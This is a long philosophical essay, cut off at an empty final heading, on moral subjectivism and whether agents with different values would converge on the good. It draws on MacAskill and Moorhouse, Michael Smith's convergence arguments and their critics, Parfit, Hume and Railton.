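# Moral subjectivism and the value of the future: would agents with different values converge?

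## What subjectivism says, and why convergence matters for the future

Moral subjectivism is the view that what is good or right depends on the attitudes of the agent who is judging. It is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Its main rival is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. The choice between these views makes little difference in daily life, since a realist and a subjectivist who both hate cruelty will both try to stop it. It matters more for longtermists, who think that the effects of present choices on the far future matter enormously. Other people will run that future, and their values may differ greatly from those of anyone alive today. A realist can hope that they will discover what is good, but a subjectivist judges their world by her own attitudes, so she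 needs to know whether they will come to share her values or, failing that, bring about the sort of world she values anyway.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is part of a Forethought essay series on improving the futures in which humanity survives. They assume that only a small range of possible futures achieves most of the possible value, and ask whether people would reach that range by coming to agree about the good, or by trading with one another despite disagreeing. They think wide agreement is unlikely, whether or not moral realism is true, and put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. MacAskill had once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of what it could be; the essay's arguments moved him to between 5% and 10%. These are one person's rough estimates, but they show how much he thinks the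 future's value depends on convergence and bargaining.

### Realism and two forms of subjectivism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond to explain the difference between realism and subjectivism. If everyone believed the diamond was not made of carbon, everyone would be wrong, but if everyone thought it was worth more than $1,000, it would be. Realists think goodness is like the diamond's composition. Subjectivists think it is more like the price, except that each agent sets its own and no market settles their disagreements.

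On simple subjectivism, outcome A is better than outcome B if and only if the person judging prefers A to B. Idealising subjectivism instead appeals to the attitudes she would have after improved reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) defines it as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealising process. Evaluative attitudes include desires, cares, commitments and judgements. The process might give the agent all the relevant facts, make her imagine them vividly, or remove contradictions from her preferences.

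In one of Carlsmith's cases, Denny can spend $10,000 on a grand piano or give it to the Against Malaria Foundation, where he knows it would save several lives in expectation. He is inclined to buy the piano, but if he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, he would want to donate. According to simple subjectivism, the piano is better relative to Denny because he prefers it, while according to idealising subjectivism, the donation is better relative to him because he would prefer it after imagining those lives. A realist thinks one option is better whatever Denny wants, now or later. Suppose she thinks it is the donation. Suppose also that Denny has a neighbour, who isn't in Carlsmith's example, who imagines the same lives just as vividly and still wants the piano. The realist thinks the neighbour is mistaken. The idealising subjectivist has to say that the piano is better relative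 to the neighbour, and that no further fact makes one of the two men right. The more people there are like the neighbour, the less idealised values converge.

The words "and because" in Carlsmith's definition distinguish idealising subjectivism from realism. A realist could agree that a fully informed Denny would want whatever is good, since full information includes the facts about goodness. The idealising subjectivist holds instead that the donation is good relative to Denny because he would want it. Convergence alone therefore cannot decide between the two views. Even if every idealised agent ended up with the same attitudes, idealising subjectivism could still be true, provided that those attitudes explained the value.

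People are drawn to the idealising version partly because it leaves room for error. Carlsmith's Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that the puppy is a simple robot with no consciousness. Another of his characters prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap her holiday tickets accordingly. Both seem to have gone wrong, and an appeal to what they would want on reflection explains how, without bringing in moral facts that hold independently of anyone's attitudes. (What counts as improved reflection is much harder to say.)

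Authors use these labels differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers "non-objectivism" for the wider family of views, because many philosophers reserve "subjectivism" for the thesis about language that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". Others count views like Carlsmith's as realist because values exist according to those views, though *The Case against Evaluative Realism* calls that sense of the word "cheap". Relativism is a separate idea. Someone who thinks that different castes have different duties, and that this is simply how the universe is, would be both a relativist and a realist.

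### How idealisation reopens the question

On the simple view, a person who hopes that the future will share her values has almost no grounds for that hope. The future would have to move towards the preferences she happens to have today, and Forethought points out that it cannot do that for everybody, because people's preferences differ. Many of those preferences also concern the person who has them, so two people can have similar desires without wanting the same state of the world. If each wants above all not to starve, and there is food for only one of them, they want opposite outcomes.

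Idealisation could reduce moral disagreement, because some of it may come from ignorance or confusion. Two voters can disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences, in which case they would agree if they were better informed. The subjectivist therefore needs to know whether different people would end up with the same values, or nearly the same, after idealisation.

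In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and then asks who "we" are. If "we" means everyone, nothing that idealised people disagree about is a value, and if they disagree about everything, there are no values. If each person answers for herself, value is relative to each person. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* presents this choice as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Carlsmith's version accepts the second option from the start, since it defines value relative to an agent. A subjectivist of this sort can keep her ethics if people fail to converge, but futures shaped by other people's values will be worse by her standards.

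### Agreement in belief, in motive and in result

"Convergence" can mean that agents come to hold the same moral beliefs, have the same motives, or bring about similar states of the world. One can happen without the others. Value convergence covers both beliefs and motives, and occurs when agents who start with different values come to hold nearly the same ones. Outcome convergence means only that agents produce similar states of the world, whether or not their values agree.

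These kinds of convergence can easily occur separately. Two people can agree that they ought to give more to charity while only one of them gives. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant experience is good for a person, will vote to fund the same hospital as someone who thinks that only the satisfaction of preferences is, because health contributes to both. Forethought describes a future that evolutionary forces shape without anyone deliberately choosing it, in which society could collectively fail to act on a moral view even if nearly everybody held it.

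MacAskill and Moorhouse set a demanding standard called WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence). It requires most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes a future good and to be significantly motivated by it. For an idealising subjectivist, "accurate" can only mean close to what she herself would endorse after reflection, so she could judge that the standard had not been met even if the whole world shared a single set of values.

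Philosophers disagree about how closely moral judgement is tied to motivation. *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* (Strandberg 2007) defines internalism about moral judgement as the view that it is analytically necessary that a person who judges an action right is motivated, at least to some extent, to perform it. Externalists deny this. They think a judgement motivates only with the help of a separate motive, such as sympathy, which may be very common among human beings but is not guaranteed.

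Both sides of the dispute accept that people's motives tend to change with their moral judgements, and they often disagree about why. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, a woman who joins protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced, after long discussion, that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists say that the new judgement brings the new motive with it. Externalists point to the amoralist, a person who makes sincere moral judgements but is unmoved by them, and argue that such a person must be possible because we can conceive of one. Internalists reply that the amoralist is insincere or hasn't grasped the concepts. Many internalists have also weakened their claim to allow for depression and weakness of will. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* describes this shift towards a conditional form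 of the view.

A good person might want the good de dicto, meaning whatever turns out to be best, or de re, meaning particular things that happen to be best. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is best. Her desire is only de re if she would carry on after learning that something else was better, but if she would change course, she is moved at least in part by the good de dicto. The philosopher Michael Smith thought that externalists could explain why motives follow judgements only by crediting good people with the de dicto desire alone. He called such a desire a fetish, because good people care about their children, their friends and justice, and not merely about doing whatever is right. Strandberg answers that de re desires can explain much of the link between judgement and motive. For example, a woman who already wants to help people in need will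 start giving to beggars once she decides that helping people in need is what makes actions right. He grants that people will not always have such a desire beforehand.

That concession matters for convergence because argument can move people who have only de re desires only as far as those desires reach. To follow reflection wherever it leads, a person has to care about the good de dicto. MacAskill and Moorhouse have this motive in mind, but they doubt that it is common. Someone choosing a birthday present for a partner might suspect that after endless ethical reflection he would spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. They suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good as such confusing, expect it to change nothing, or regard their idealised selves as alien and unwelcome. They cite no survey, though their suspicion fits how people behave.

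If realism is true, people who reason well have a better chance of arriving at the same moral beliefs, but Forethought argues that the truth would probably strike most of them as strange. If externalism is also true, they could accept the truth without being motivated to act on it. If internalism is true instead, they might avoid learning something that would move them to act against their interests. Under subjectivism, what is good for each person is much closer to what she already wants, but what is good for one person is less likely to be good for another. Motivation remains a smaller problem, because a person may still ignore what her idealised self would want.

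### What a civilisation's values might become

An unsigned, undated working draft, *Should we expect moral convergence?*, sets out rival hypotheses about which values civilisations end up with over very long periods. Its author calls it early and speculative, and it is more useful for its distinctions than for its evidence.

| Prediction | Do civilisations with different starting values end up alike? | What settles their final values |
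| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral convergence | Yes | Something that draws them to the correct values |
| Power convergence | Yes | Whatever wins wealth, technology or numbers |
| Path dependence | No | Conditions early in their development |
| Random walk | No | Chance, or a process too chaotic to predict |

"Correct" is a placeholder here, and a subjectivist can read it as "what I would want on ideal reflection". The draft's convergence hypothesis covers only civilisations that have avoided extinction, permanent collapse and dictatorship by AI, so a civilisation that suffered one of these and ended up with bad values would not be evidence against it. Path dependence means that an observer could predict a civilisation's final values from its starting point. If early values determine later ones through a process too sensitive for anyone to predict the result, the draft classifies this as a random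 walk.

Power convergence is the easiest of these to mistake for moral progress, because in both cases an observer would see different societies becoming more alike. Forethought describes one way it could happen, in which people who care about the distant future save more, grow richer, and in time control most of the resources without having persuaded anyone to share their values. Patient altruists would gain from this, but so would patient egoists and patient followers of a mistaken ideology.

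Some authors define metaethical positions by whether values would converge. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers what happens to values when people's concepts change. Very similar values might end up far apart if the result is sensitive to small initial differences, or very different values might turn out to concern aspects of a single phenomenon and merge. The post calls the divergent end of this range "moral anti-realism" and the convergent end "moral realism". These labels don't fit Carlsmith's definition, since a subjectivist can accept convergence as long as attitudes do the explaining.

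Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* divides the range more finely, and leaves cooperation and compromise aside. At one end, there are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences. In a later case, there are no such facts, but there may still be right and wrong ways to turn a jumble of drives and intuitions into settled preferences. In another, each person's reflection settles on one answer, but only for that person. In the next, the same person could reach different answers depending on whether she had coffee beforehand or the order in which she met the arguments. In the last, there are no facts even about what is rational. The coffee case is a particular problem for idealising subjectivism, because if Denny's reflection could end in several places, there is no single set of idealised values for anyone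 else to converge on.

There are three main arguments for expecting convergence. The first is that better reasoning removes the mistakes that cause people to disagree. The second is that humans share certain concerns, which would support agreement among humans but not necessarily with other kinds of mind. The third and most ambitious is the Kantian argument that reason itself commits every agent to the same basic norms.

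## The argument that better reasoning brings agents together

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) depends on the claim that fully rational people would all have the same basic desires, which Hubin, in *Converging on values*, calls the convergence hypothesis. The problem in the title is that three plausible ideas seem inconsistent: morality is objective, moral judgements have a necessary connection with motivation, and, as David Hume held, people act on desires combined with beliefs about how to satisfy them. If people just happen to desire different things, it is hard to see how a single moral truth could apply to them all and also motivate each of them. Smith answered that these differences would disappear under full rationality. If the convergence hypothesis is true, an idealising subjectivist has much less to fear from a future that other people control, because anyone who reflects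 well enough will want what she would want if she did the same.

### Smith's argument, step by step

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) distinguishes two kinds of reason: the desires and beliefs that explain why someone acted, and the considerations that would justify the act. On his 1994 account, an agent has a justifying reason to do something if her fully rational self would want her to do it. The fully rational self is an adviser, not an example to copy. Smith imagines a man who wants only pleasure and would get more of it in the long run from an apple than from a chocolate. His fully rational self would eat the apple. But if the man can resist the chocolate only through painful self-control, his fully rational self might tell him to eat the chocolate.

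*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) lists the conditions for full rationality, most of which Smith took from Bernard Williams. The agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes finding the means to her ends and imagining her options properly. Smith added that she must not be suffering from depression or apathy, and must want her desires to be coherent and justified. This is a much higher standard than good sense. Someone who leaves a building when the fire alarm sounds is being sensible, but if there is no fire, she has a false belief and so isn't fully rational. None of the conditions specifies what the agent has to want. If Smith had made agreement a condition of rationality, the claim that rational agents agree would have been trivial.

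Smith then argues that talk of reasons presupposes convergence. If each speaker used "reason" to mean "reason for me", a person who said there was a reason to keep a promise and a person who denied it would be talking past each other. He also thinks that reasons would be arbitrary if they depended on whatever desires people happened to start with, and that arbitrary considerations cannot justify anything. He therefore requires agreement among all possible rational agents. Smith imagines a world in which everyone wants only to have as much pleasure as possible. Its inhabitants agree, but only by accident, since the inhabitants of some other possible world might all want something else. Sobel notes that if agreement among actual people were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

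So far this is a claim about what must be true for there to be any reasons. Smith pointed to history as evidence that fully rational agents would agree. Moral arguments tend to persuade people, and he thought the best explanation was that people were gradually arriving at a priori moral truths, which can be known through reflection alone. He expected more agreement as religious influence declined and people got better at critical thinking.

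### What it means to want the same thing

Sobel points out that Smith's kind of convergence is a match between desires from each agent's own point of view, not agreement about which state of the world to bring about. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves have converged in this sense, and so would all fully rational agents if each wanted only her own pleasure. A subjectivist worried about the far future should take little comfort from this, because agents who had converged this way might still fight over the same resources.

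Smith also had to account for tastes, since nobody expects perfect reasoning to make everyone prefer beer to wine. He treated a person's preferences as part of her circumstances. He prefers beer, but he agrees that if he preferred wine he would have a reason to visit the good wine bar, so he and the wine drinker agree about what to do in each situation. Sobel considers this solution neat but limited. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but is happy to eat it in any situation where he would like it. However, he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Gibbard calls such commitments ideals. Full convergence would require rational agents to agree about which of their preferences are ideals, and to share those ideals.

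Many ideals have nothing to do with morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others treat it as a matter of taste. A person can hold such an ideal without thinking that reason demands it of her or anyone else. Sobel concludes that Smith must say full rationality would remove all such personal ideals, which is hard to believe.

Sobel also denies that reasons require convergence. Two people can argue about what a third has reason to do, and if reasons depend on her desires, they are arguing about what she would want after deliberating properly. The answer may be hard to find, but it is no more relative to the speaker than the effects of red wine on the body. Arbitrary desires can also give reasons, as a liking for chocolate ice cream gives a person a reason to choose chocolate. If Smith were right, a single fully rational dissenter would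 leave everyone without a reason to avoid pain. *The Moral Problem* is equally vulnerable on moral questions. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* takes up Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal, and argues that Smith's test for moral rightness requires unanimity and that he has no adequate reply to the criminal.

Smith wrote in 2024 that he had been wrong to demand convergence on non-moral desires, because their arbitrariness leaves people free to decide how to live. He still thinks moral reasons apply to everyone, whatever they want.

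### Coherent desires that conflict

Suppose Nora wants as much pleasant experience as possible, whoever has it, and Tom wants as many people as possible to run their own lives. Both know all the facts, rank outcomes consistently, and have vividly imagined what they would give up. They have to decide what to do with an empty planet. Nora wants to fill it with beings in permanent bliss who never make a decision, while Tom wants to fill it with people who farm, quarrel and fail at things they chose to attempt. Each set of desires is general and unified, and neither person has made a mistake that the other could point out.

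Greater coherence might even make Nora and Tom disagree more. Perhaps they both began with mixed desires, so that Nora somewhat liked independence and Tom somewhat liked comfort. Smith's procedure requires them to make their desires more general and unified. The simplest way for Nora to do this is to value independence only as a source of pleasure, and for Tom it is to value comfort only because it helps people run their lives. At the start they might have split the planet without much regret, but now each would see the other's half as wasted.

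A blog post, *Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith, who described a priori truths as what we would all believe if we made our beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible, and values as what we would all desire if we did the same with our desires. According to the post, we have as much reason to expect desires to converge as beliefs. But when two coherent sets of beliefs contradict each other, at least one contains an error, which both believers can look for. Nora's and Tom's desires can't both be satisfied, though neither is false. Smith himself now says that truth keeps well-founded beliefs from being arbitrary, and that it isn't obvious what could do the same for desires.

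In 1994 he tried to close the gap by arguing that a person is incoherent if she believes something is desirable but doesn't desire it. On this view, when the arguments of moral philosophy change her beliefs about what is desirable, her desires should change too, and ideal reasoners who came to agree about what is desirable would want the same things.

Smith now thinks this argument fails, and credits the objection to the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. He illustrates it with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Shinger is a utilitarian, while Shcanlon thinks morality consists of principles people could agree on. Both are excellent philosophers, and each considers the other's premises carefully and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Whether either is an ideal reasoner depends on whose premises are credible, because good reasoning from bad premises leads to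 bad conclusions. Smith cannot give the natural definition of credible premises, as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he had defined the desirable as whatever ideal reasoners would agree on. He would need to know what they agreed on before he could tell who they were. In 1994 he had blamed failures to converge on group-think and intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he never showed how to identify either without first deciding who was right, and calls his attempt to vindicate ordinary morality in this way a failure.

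It is a large concession. The procedure might still settle every dispute that comes from ignorance or muddle, which may be a great many disputes. It gives no reason to expect agreement between people like Nora and Tom, whose differences survive it. (Sharon Street's ideally coherent eccentrics, imagined agents with bizarre values and no error of fact or logic, are more extreme cases of the same kind.)

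### What an ideal agent would have to want

In the later paper *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) starts from the nature of agency and hopes to show that anyone who responded rationally to her situation would choose to act morally. Smith has to answer Hume, who thought that wanting something for its own sake cannot be true or false, and concluded that reason cannot criticise it. Smith imagines a man who knowingly tortures a baby for fun and wants nothing except fun. On Hume's view, the man may have made no mistake, and might even be irrational if he held back.

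Smith replies with a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because they are part of what it is to be an agent. His 2024 article sets out the main steps of the argument, starting with parasites. A parasite is a living thing that feeds on a host, and one parasite can be better at this than another, whatever anybody thinks of parasites. An agent is something that forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, so one agent can likewise be better than another as an agent. The best possible agent always does what it has most reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning that its success doesn't depend on luck and would continue if circumstances changed.

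Smith argues that success is fragile even for an agent who has self-control and is ideal by Hume's standards, meaning fully informed and coherent. His desires may change, and his current ones may lead him to thwart his later ones. For example, a devout young man who expects to lose his faith might give all his savings to his church now so that his older self cannot spend them on anything else. Other agents may also want things that require them to interfere with him. He is safe from them only if their desires happen to suit his, he can overpower them, or they cannot reach him.

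Smith tries to fix this by adding two more desires to his account of the ideal agent. The first is that all agents have the capacities to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, which Smith shortens to a desire that everyone be helped. The second is not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, as long as they are not interfering with others. An agent who lacks these desires can be criticized for it, and can use self-control to act as she would if she had them. Smith adds that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so nobody in their world is a threat. Smith's account is as simple as Hume's, since neither posits anything beyond the natural world, but agents who fit Smith's account succeed more robustly, which he takes as a reason to prefer it. He leaves open whether a third account would be better than both.

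If the argument works, it restores a necessary convergence, though Smith describes it as more limited than the one he argued for in 1994. Every possible ideal agent would want to help and not to interfere, but beyond that each could want anything. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) presents the result as two moral principles for people to weigh against each other, one resembling a consequentialist principle and the other a deontological one (deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results).

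Bukoski (2016) gave the most sustained critique in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, divides it into two objections. The first is that Smith cannot defend the premises he needs to show that these desires are part of ideal agency. The second is that, even if they are, Smith's earlier account of reasons cannot show why they should matter to ordinary agents. Lindeman thinks Smith can answer both.

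One weak premise seems to be the step from an agent's own future to everybody else's. An agent will be more successful if he wants not to interfere with his own later projects, and if other people want not to interfere with him. But if he wants not to interfere with them, that makes them more successful and does little for him. A selfish agent with considerate neighbours would have all the security he needed. Smith rules out this case by requiring everyone in the ideal agent's world to be ideal too, but a reader who doubts that being considerate is part of being good at agency will doubt that requirement for the same reason.

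The objection about ordinary agents is just as serious. A tapeworm can be a poor specimen of its kind without having done anything it had reason not to do, and the torturer might say the same of himself. Other constitutivists face similar problems. In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, David Enoch, a critic of constitutivism, notes that if Smith is right, Smith's version is better placed than earlier ones to meet the standard objections.

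Even if Smith can answer these objections, his two desires would settle only part of what a subjectivist wants to know. They would protect her from the torturer and from anyone who wanted to conquer or enslave her. They matter much less for the empty planet, where there is nobody to help or interfere with. Nora and Tom could both respect every existing agent and still disagree about which beings to create there. Smith admits his argument leaves the content and weight of the two desires very vague. He thinks people could make them more precise by doing more philosophy or agreeing on social rules. But if they have to agree on rules, they are bargaining, so reason has not brought their values together.

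### If there are moral facts to discover

In 1994 Smith explained moral agreement by saying that people discover moral truths, but on his account those truths depended on what ideal reasoners would all want. Realists can say instead that the truths hold whatever anyone wants. Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* that people under ideal conditions would have nearly the same normative beliefs. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith describes Parfit's position as a version of Objectivism, which opposes every form of subjectivism. Parfit thinks the nature of a thing can itself give us reasons to want it. The nature of well-being, for instance, gives everyone a reason to want more of it, no matter whose it is. On this view, the torturer in Smith's example has overlooked something, and better reasoning might lead him to see it.

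On this view, Shinger and Shcanlon are not stuck, at least in principle, because there is a fact about whose premises are true. That fact doesn't depend on what ideal reasoners would agree on, so Smith's circle doesn't arise. But people may still fail to find that fact. Smith accepts McGrath's point that a realist can do without convergence, and that only realists who think moral truths must be accessible to reason have to expect it. Parfit himself had been more cautious in 1984, when he wrote, in a passage Sobel quotes, that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and that nobody could yet predict whether its practitioners would agree, as mathematicians do.

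Ideal conditions would have to include knowing the relevant facts, thinking hard about the arguments and being free from distorting influences. The last condition can be misused to dismiss any disagreement. Friedrich Nietzsche, whom Parfit discusses, was intelligent and well read, yet he rejected much of ordinary morality. A believer in convergence can say that something distorted his judgement, or that he disagreed with the rest of us less than he seems to. Either might be true, but the claim needs evidence other than his disagreement. Otherwise, the prediction that agents would agree under ideal conditions can't be refuted.

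A subjectivist can use Parfit's claim without accepting realism. If everyone would have nearly the same normative beliefs under ideal conditions, that includes her and the people who run the future. But she would want to know why they would all agree. A realist can say that the truth led them to the same beliefs, while a subjectivist has to explain the agreement by some feature that reflective people share.

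New experiences might lead agents with different values to agree. Someone who has never been deeply in love, or felt the calm that long meditation can bring, might think little of these states, then change her mind as soon as she experiences them. Perhaps feeling a good state reveals its goodness, much as seeing red reveals what red looks like. If so, people from very different cultures could agree that a state is good without accepting one another's premises. Williams's account of deliberation allows for something similar, since he thought people are open to criticism if they lack a desire they would have after vividly imagining its object.

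Experiencing bliss may convince a person that it is good while she is in it, but she can't learn from the experience whether bliss is better than independence, whether a stranger's bliss matters as much as her own, or whether anyone ought to fill a planet with it. Nora and Tom could each spend a year in bliss and still disagree afterwards. Some experiences also interfere with judgement. If a drug made everyone who took it certain that nothing else mattered, we could learn about the drug from their agreement, but very little about value. And even if human reactions are reliable, they might not extend to minds that are built differently.

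A more recent hope is that better reasoners than us will bring people to agreement. Forethought considers a future in which each person has superintelligent AI advisers and can run billions of reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advisers to clear up factual disagreements, along with mistakes that people recognise as soon as someone points them out. They also think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. But they don't expect this to bring most people to the same view. People will start with different views and endorse different ways of reflecting, so an adviser that faithfully follows each person's preferred method could lead them to very different conclusions without making an error.

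### From shared belief to shared motive

Even if the realists are right and people in the future hold the same true moral beliefs, the world they build will still depend on what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that neither externalism nor internalism ensures that people with the same moral beliefs will have the same motives.

If internalism is true, agents who share a moral belief also share some motivation to act on it, but the belief is harder to share. Suppose a landowner hears a sound argument that he ought to give away his land and finds no fault in it, but has no desire to give the land away. An externalist can say that he has accepted the conclusion, while an internalist has to say that he hasn't really accepted it, so on the internalist's view the disagreement remains. Internalists also require only some motivation, so the landowner might accept the conclusion, feel a weak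 desire to give the land away, and still keep it. A realist who wants to predict a good future needs the motive to be strong enough to outweigh competing desires, and neither internalism nor externalism guarantees that.

Smith (1994) partly answered this by holding that ideal reasoners want what they believe to be desirable. But real people often live with the incoherence of believing something is desirable and not wanting it.

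For an idealising subjectivist, the gap is between what people want now and what they would want after reflection. Even if everyone would want the same things after reflection, this would not help her if nobody took those wants into account.

### Agreement that argument did not produce

Smith's historical evidence still needs an answer, since a long record of people reasoning their way to agreement would give some support to convergence even if nobody could explain it. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, finds similar arguments in several other philosophers. Michael Huemer, for example, points to changes in moral belief about slavery, torture, war, women's suffrage and colonisation. He thinks the best explanation of this trend towards liberal views is that they are correct and people have come to see it. Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that moral agreement has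 grown, and asks why.

A moral argument supports Smith's or Huemer's conclusion only if people changed their minds because they recognised that the argument was sound. Hassan describes several other causes of agreement, which he calls arational. Some speakers are persuasive because they are eloquent or good-looking. In one study he cites, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when it came from an attractive woman. People also dislike standing out. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif projected a spot of light in a dark room so that it seemed to move, and his subjects at first saw very different movements. When they had to describe what they saw in front of a group, their judgements converged. Hassan suggests that the pressure to conform may be greater in moral matters, because people judge one another's characters by their moral views.

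Power can also bring values together, and more thoroughly. When one group occupies another's land, the conquered people may become a minority in a state whose schools and institutions teach the conqueror's values, and their children become less and less able to argue against those values. Forethought gives the example of polygamy among the Mormons. It was a defining practice of their church, and the US federal government put intense pressure on the church to end it. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation forbidding plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who compared only the beliefs before and after might think that moral argument had changed them.

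Sobel had already argued in 1999 that Smith needs a string of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Agreement between people who grew up with the same moral vocabulary is much weaker evidence, because they may have agreed from the beginning without noticing it. The historical record is even harder to use because much of the moral argument that has produced agreement relied on religious authority, which Smith expects ideal reasoners to do without. The burden of proof Sobel describes still falls on anyone who argues from history, since Hassan's examples show how many other explanations are available.

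These examples weaken the inference from growing agreement to what rational people would believe, though they do not prove that argument had no part in the abolition of slavery or the spread of the vote. Williams went further. He thought that people might well converge in ethics one day, but that it would be wrong to explain their agreement by the way things are, as we can in science. A realist will reject that claim, but she then has to show, case by case, that the moral facts helped bring about the agreement.

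Agreement can affect the future even if it has arational causes and so doesn't show that better reasoning leads to convergence. Whether the trend continues depends on its causes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically after industrialisation. If so, the trend could stop when human labour no longer has economic value. They also suggest that globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming, which would favour whatever values the most powerful countries happened to hold. A subjectivist might welcome conformity if it spread her own values, unless she also cares how people come to hold theirs. But social pressure can just as well spread values that she would reject after any amount of reflection.

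## The argument from shared human concerns

Smith wanted every possible rational agent to agree, and he never found a way to get that agreement from reason alone. A subjectivist can manage with agreement among the people who are likely to run the future. If they start out with much the same concerns as she has, they may not have to change their views much on reflection to agree. This hope is compatible with her subjectivism because it depends on what human beings are like, not on moral truths that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. But it gives her no reassurance about minds that aren't human.

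### A feeling that everyone has

In the *Conclusion* to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume assumes only that every human being has some benevolence, "some particle of the dove, kneaded into our frame", along with elements of the wolf and the serpent. This benevolence may be too weak to make anyone act. But when nothing else is at stake, people will still have a cool preference for what helps humanity over what harms it, and Hume thinks morality can develop from that preference.

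Vanity and ambition are usually stronger than humane feeling, but Hume thinks they don't lead people to want the same thing. Two ambitious men each want the promotion for themselves, while two humane people who hear of a massacre both want it to stop. Humane feeling also extends to people we will never meet, whereas a man's vanity concerns only those who have heard of him. Sobel objected that Smith's rational agents could have matching desires and still fight over the larger slice of cake. Hume's humane people avoid this problem because they want the same state of the world.

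Hume finds support in the way people talk. A man who calls someone his enemy speaks only for himself. If he calls the same person vicious, he expects his hearers to agree, so he has to set aside his own situation and judge from a point of view he shares with them. On the usual reading, this takes imagination, because we have to correct for the way sympathy makes our moral feelings vary. Chamberlain disputes this in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, arguing that Hume, at least in the *Enquiry*, thinks we automatically feel the same moral sentiment, to the same degree, towards every instance of a given character trait. If Chamberlain is right, Hume thought people agreed in moral feeling more easily than most readers suppose, which makes it harder to explain why they quarrel about morality so much.

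Hume predicts that human beings everywhere will approve of qualities that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others. He attributes exceptions to superstition, and thinks people praise celibacy, fasting and the other "monkish virtues" only where false religion has corrupted their judgement. A monk could reply that worldliness has corrupted Hume's judgement. Hume also limits the prediction to the period "while the human heart is compounded of the same elements as at present". He ends the argument less confidently than he began it. He observes that scientists had measured the earth and explained the tides while people still argued about the foundation of their moral duties, and he suspects that if a theory as obvious as his were true, everyone would have accepted it long ago.

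Even if Hume is right about what people approve of, they may do little to bring it about. Forethought considers the idea that wealth could change this. When people become millions of times richer, they will have more than enough for themselves, so even those with only a weak preference for helping others could spend most of their money on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this idea some weight, but they point out that some selfish desires never run out, such as the desire to add another galaxy to a collection or build another shrine to oneself.

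### Pressure from people whose interests count for nothing

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes stronger forces that might push people in the same direction. He begins with what is good for one person. In his example, retold by the blog Atheist Ethicist (2016), a dehydrated tourist called Lonnie can drink either milk or water. Water will make him feel better and milk worse, whatever he believes about them, and he can learn this from experience.

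Railton thinks that people's wants generally move towards their interests through this kind of trial and error. A student who thought he was cut out to be a mathematician might take courses in mathematics and philosophy and discover that philosophy suits him better. Railton therefore expects people to agree most about what is desirable where trial and error works well and where they are most alike, as in their basic motives, though he says he is in no position to judge whether such predictions are correct. He counts himself a realist because what is in a person's interest doesn't depend on what she thinks is in her interest. But he says that the value he describes is human value and exists only because humans do. A subjectivist can accept his prediction about agreement without being a realist.

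On Railton's account, the right thing to do is what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. Real societies are nowhere near this, so he needs some reason to think that they move towards it. He compares how norms work to how builders learn. If a roof collapses under snow, we might explain the collapse by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" is part of a genuine explanation, because heavy snow destroys roofs that fall short of the standard. Similarly, if a society ignores the interests of one of its groups, the group's members may become discontented, discover what they have in common, and stop cooperating or rebel. Norms that take their interests into account cause less trouble and so tend to last longer, even if nobody is aiming at justice.

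Railton therefore predicts that societies' norms will tend, unevenly, to take more people's interests into account. This prediction applies only to those who can make trouble. Forethought points out that humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organise or go on strike. Beings who are never created cannot protest either, and in the future people might design digital servants that never complain.

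Pressure doesn't always lead people to share values, either. Railton mentions a worker who becomes a manager and finds himself less responsive to employees' grievances than he had previously wanted managers to be. His interests changed with his job, and his values changed as a result. If managers treat workers fairly only because the workers could strike, they may stop when the workers lose that power.

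### What any human morality has to do

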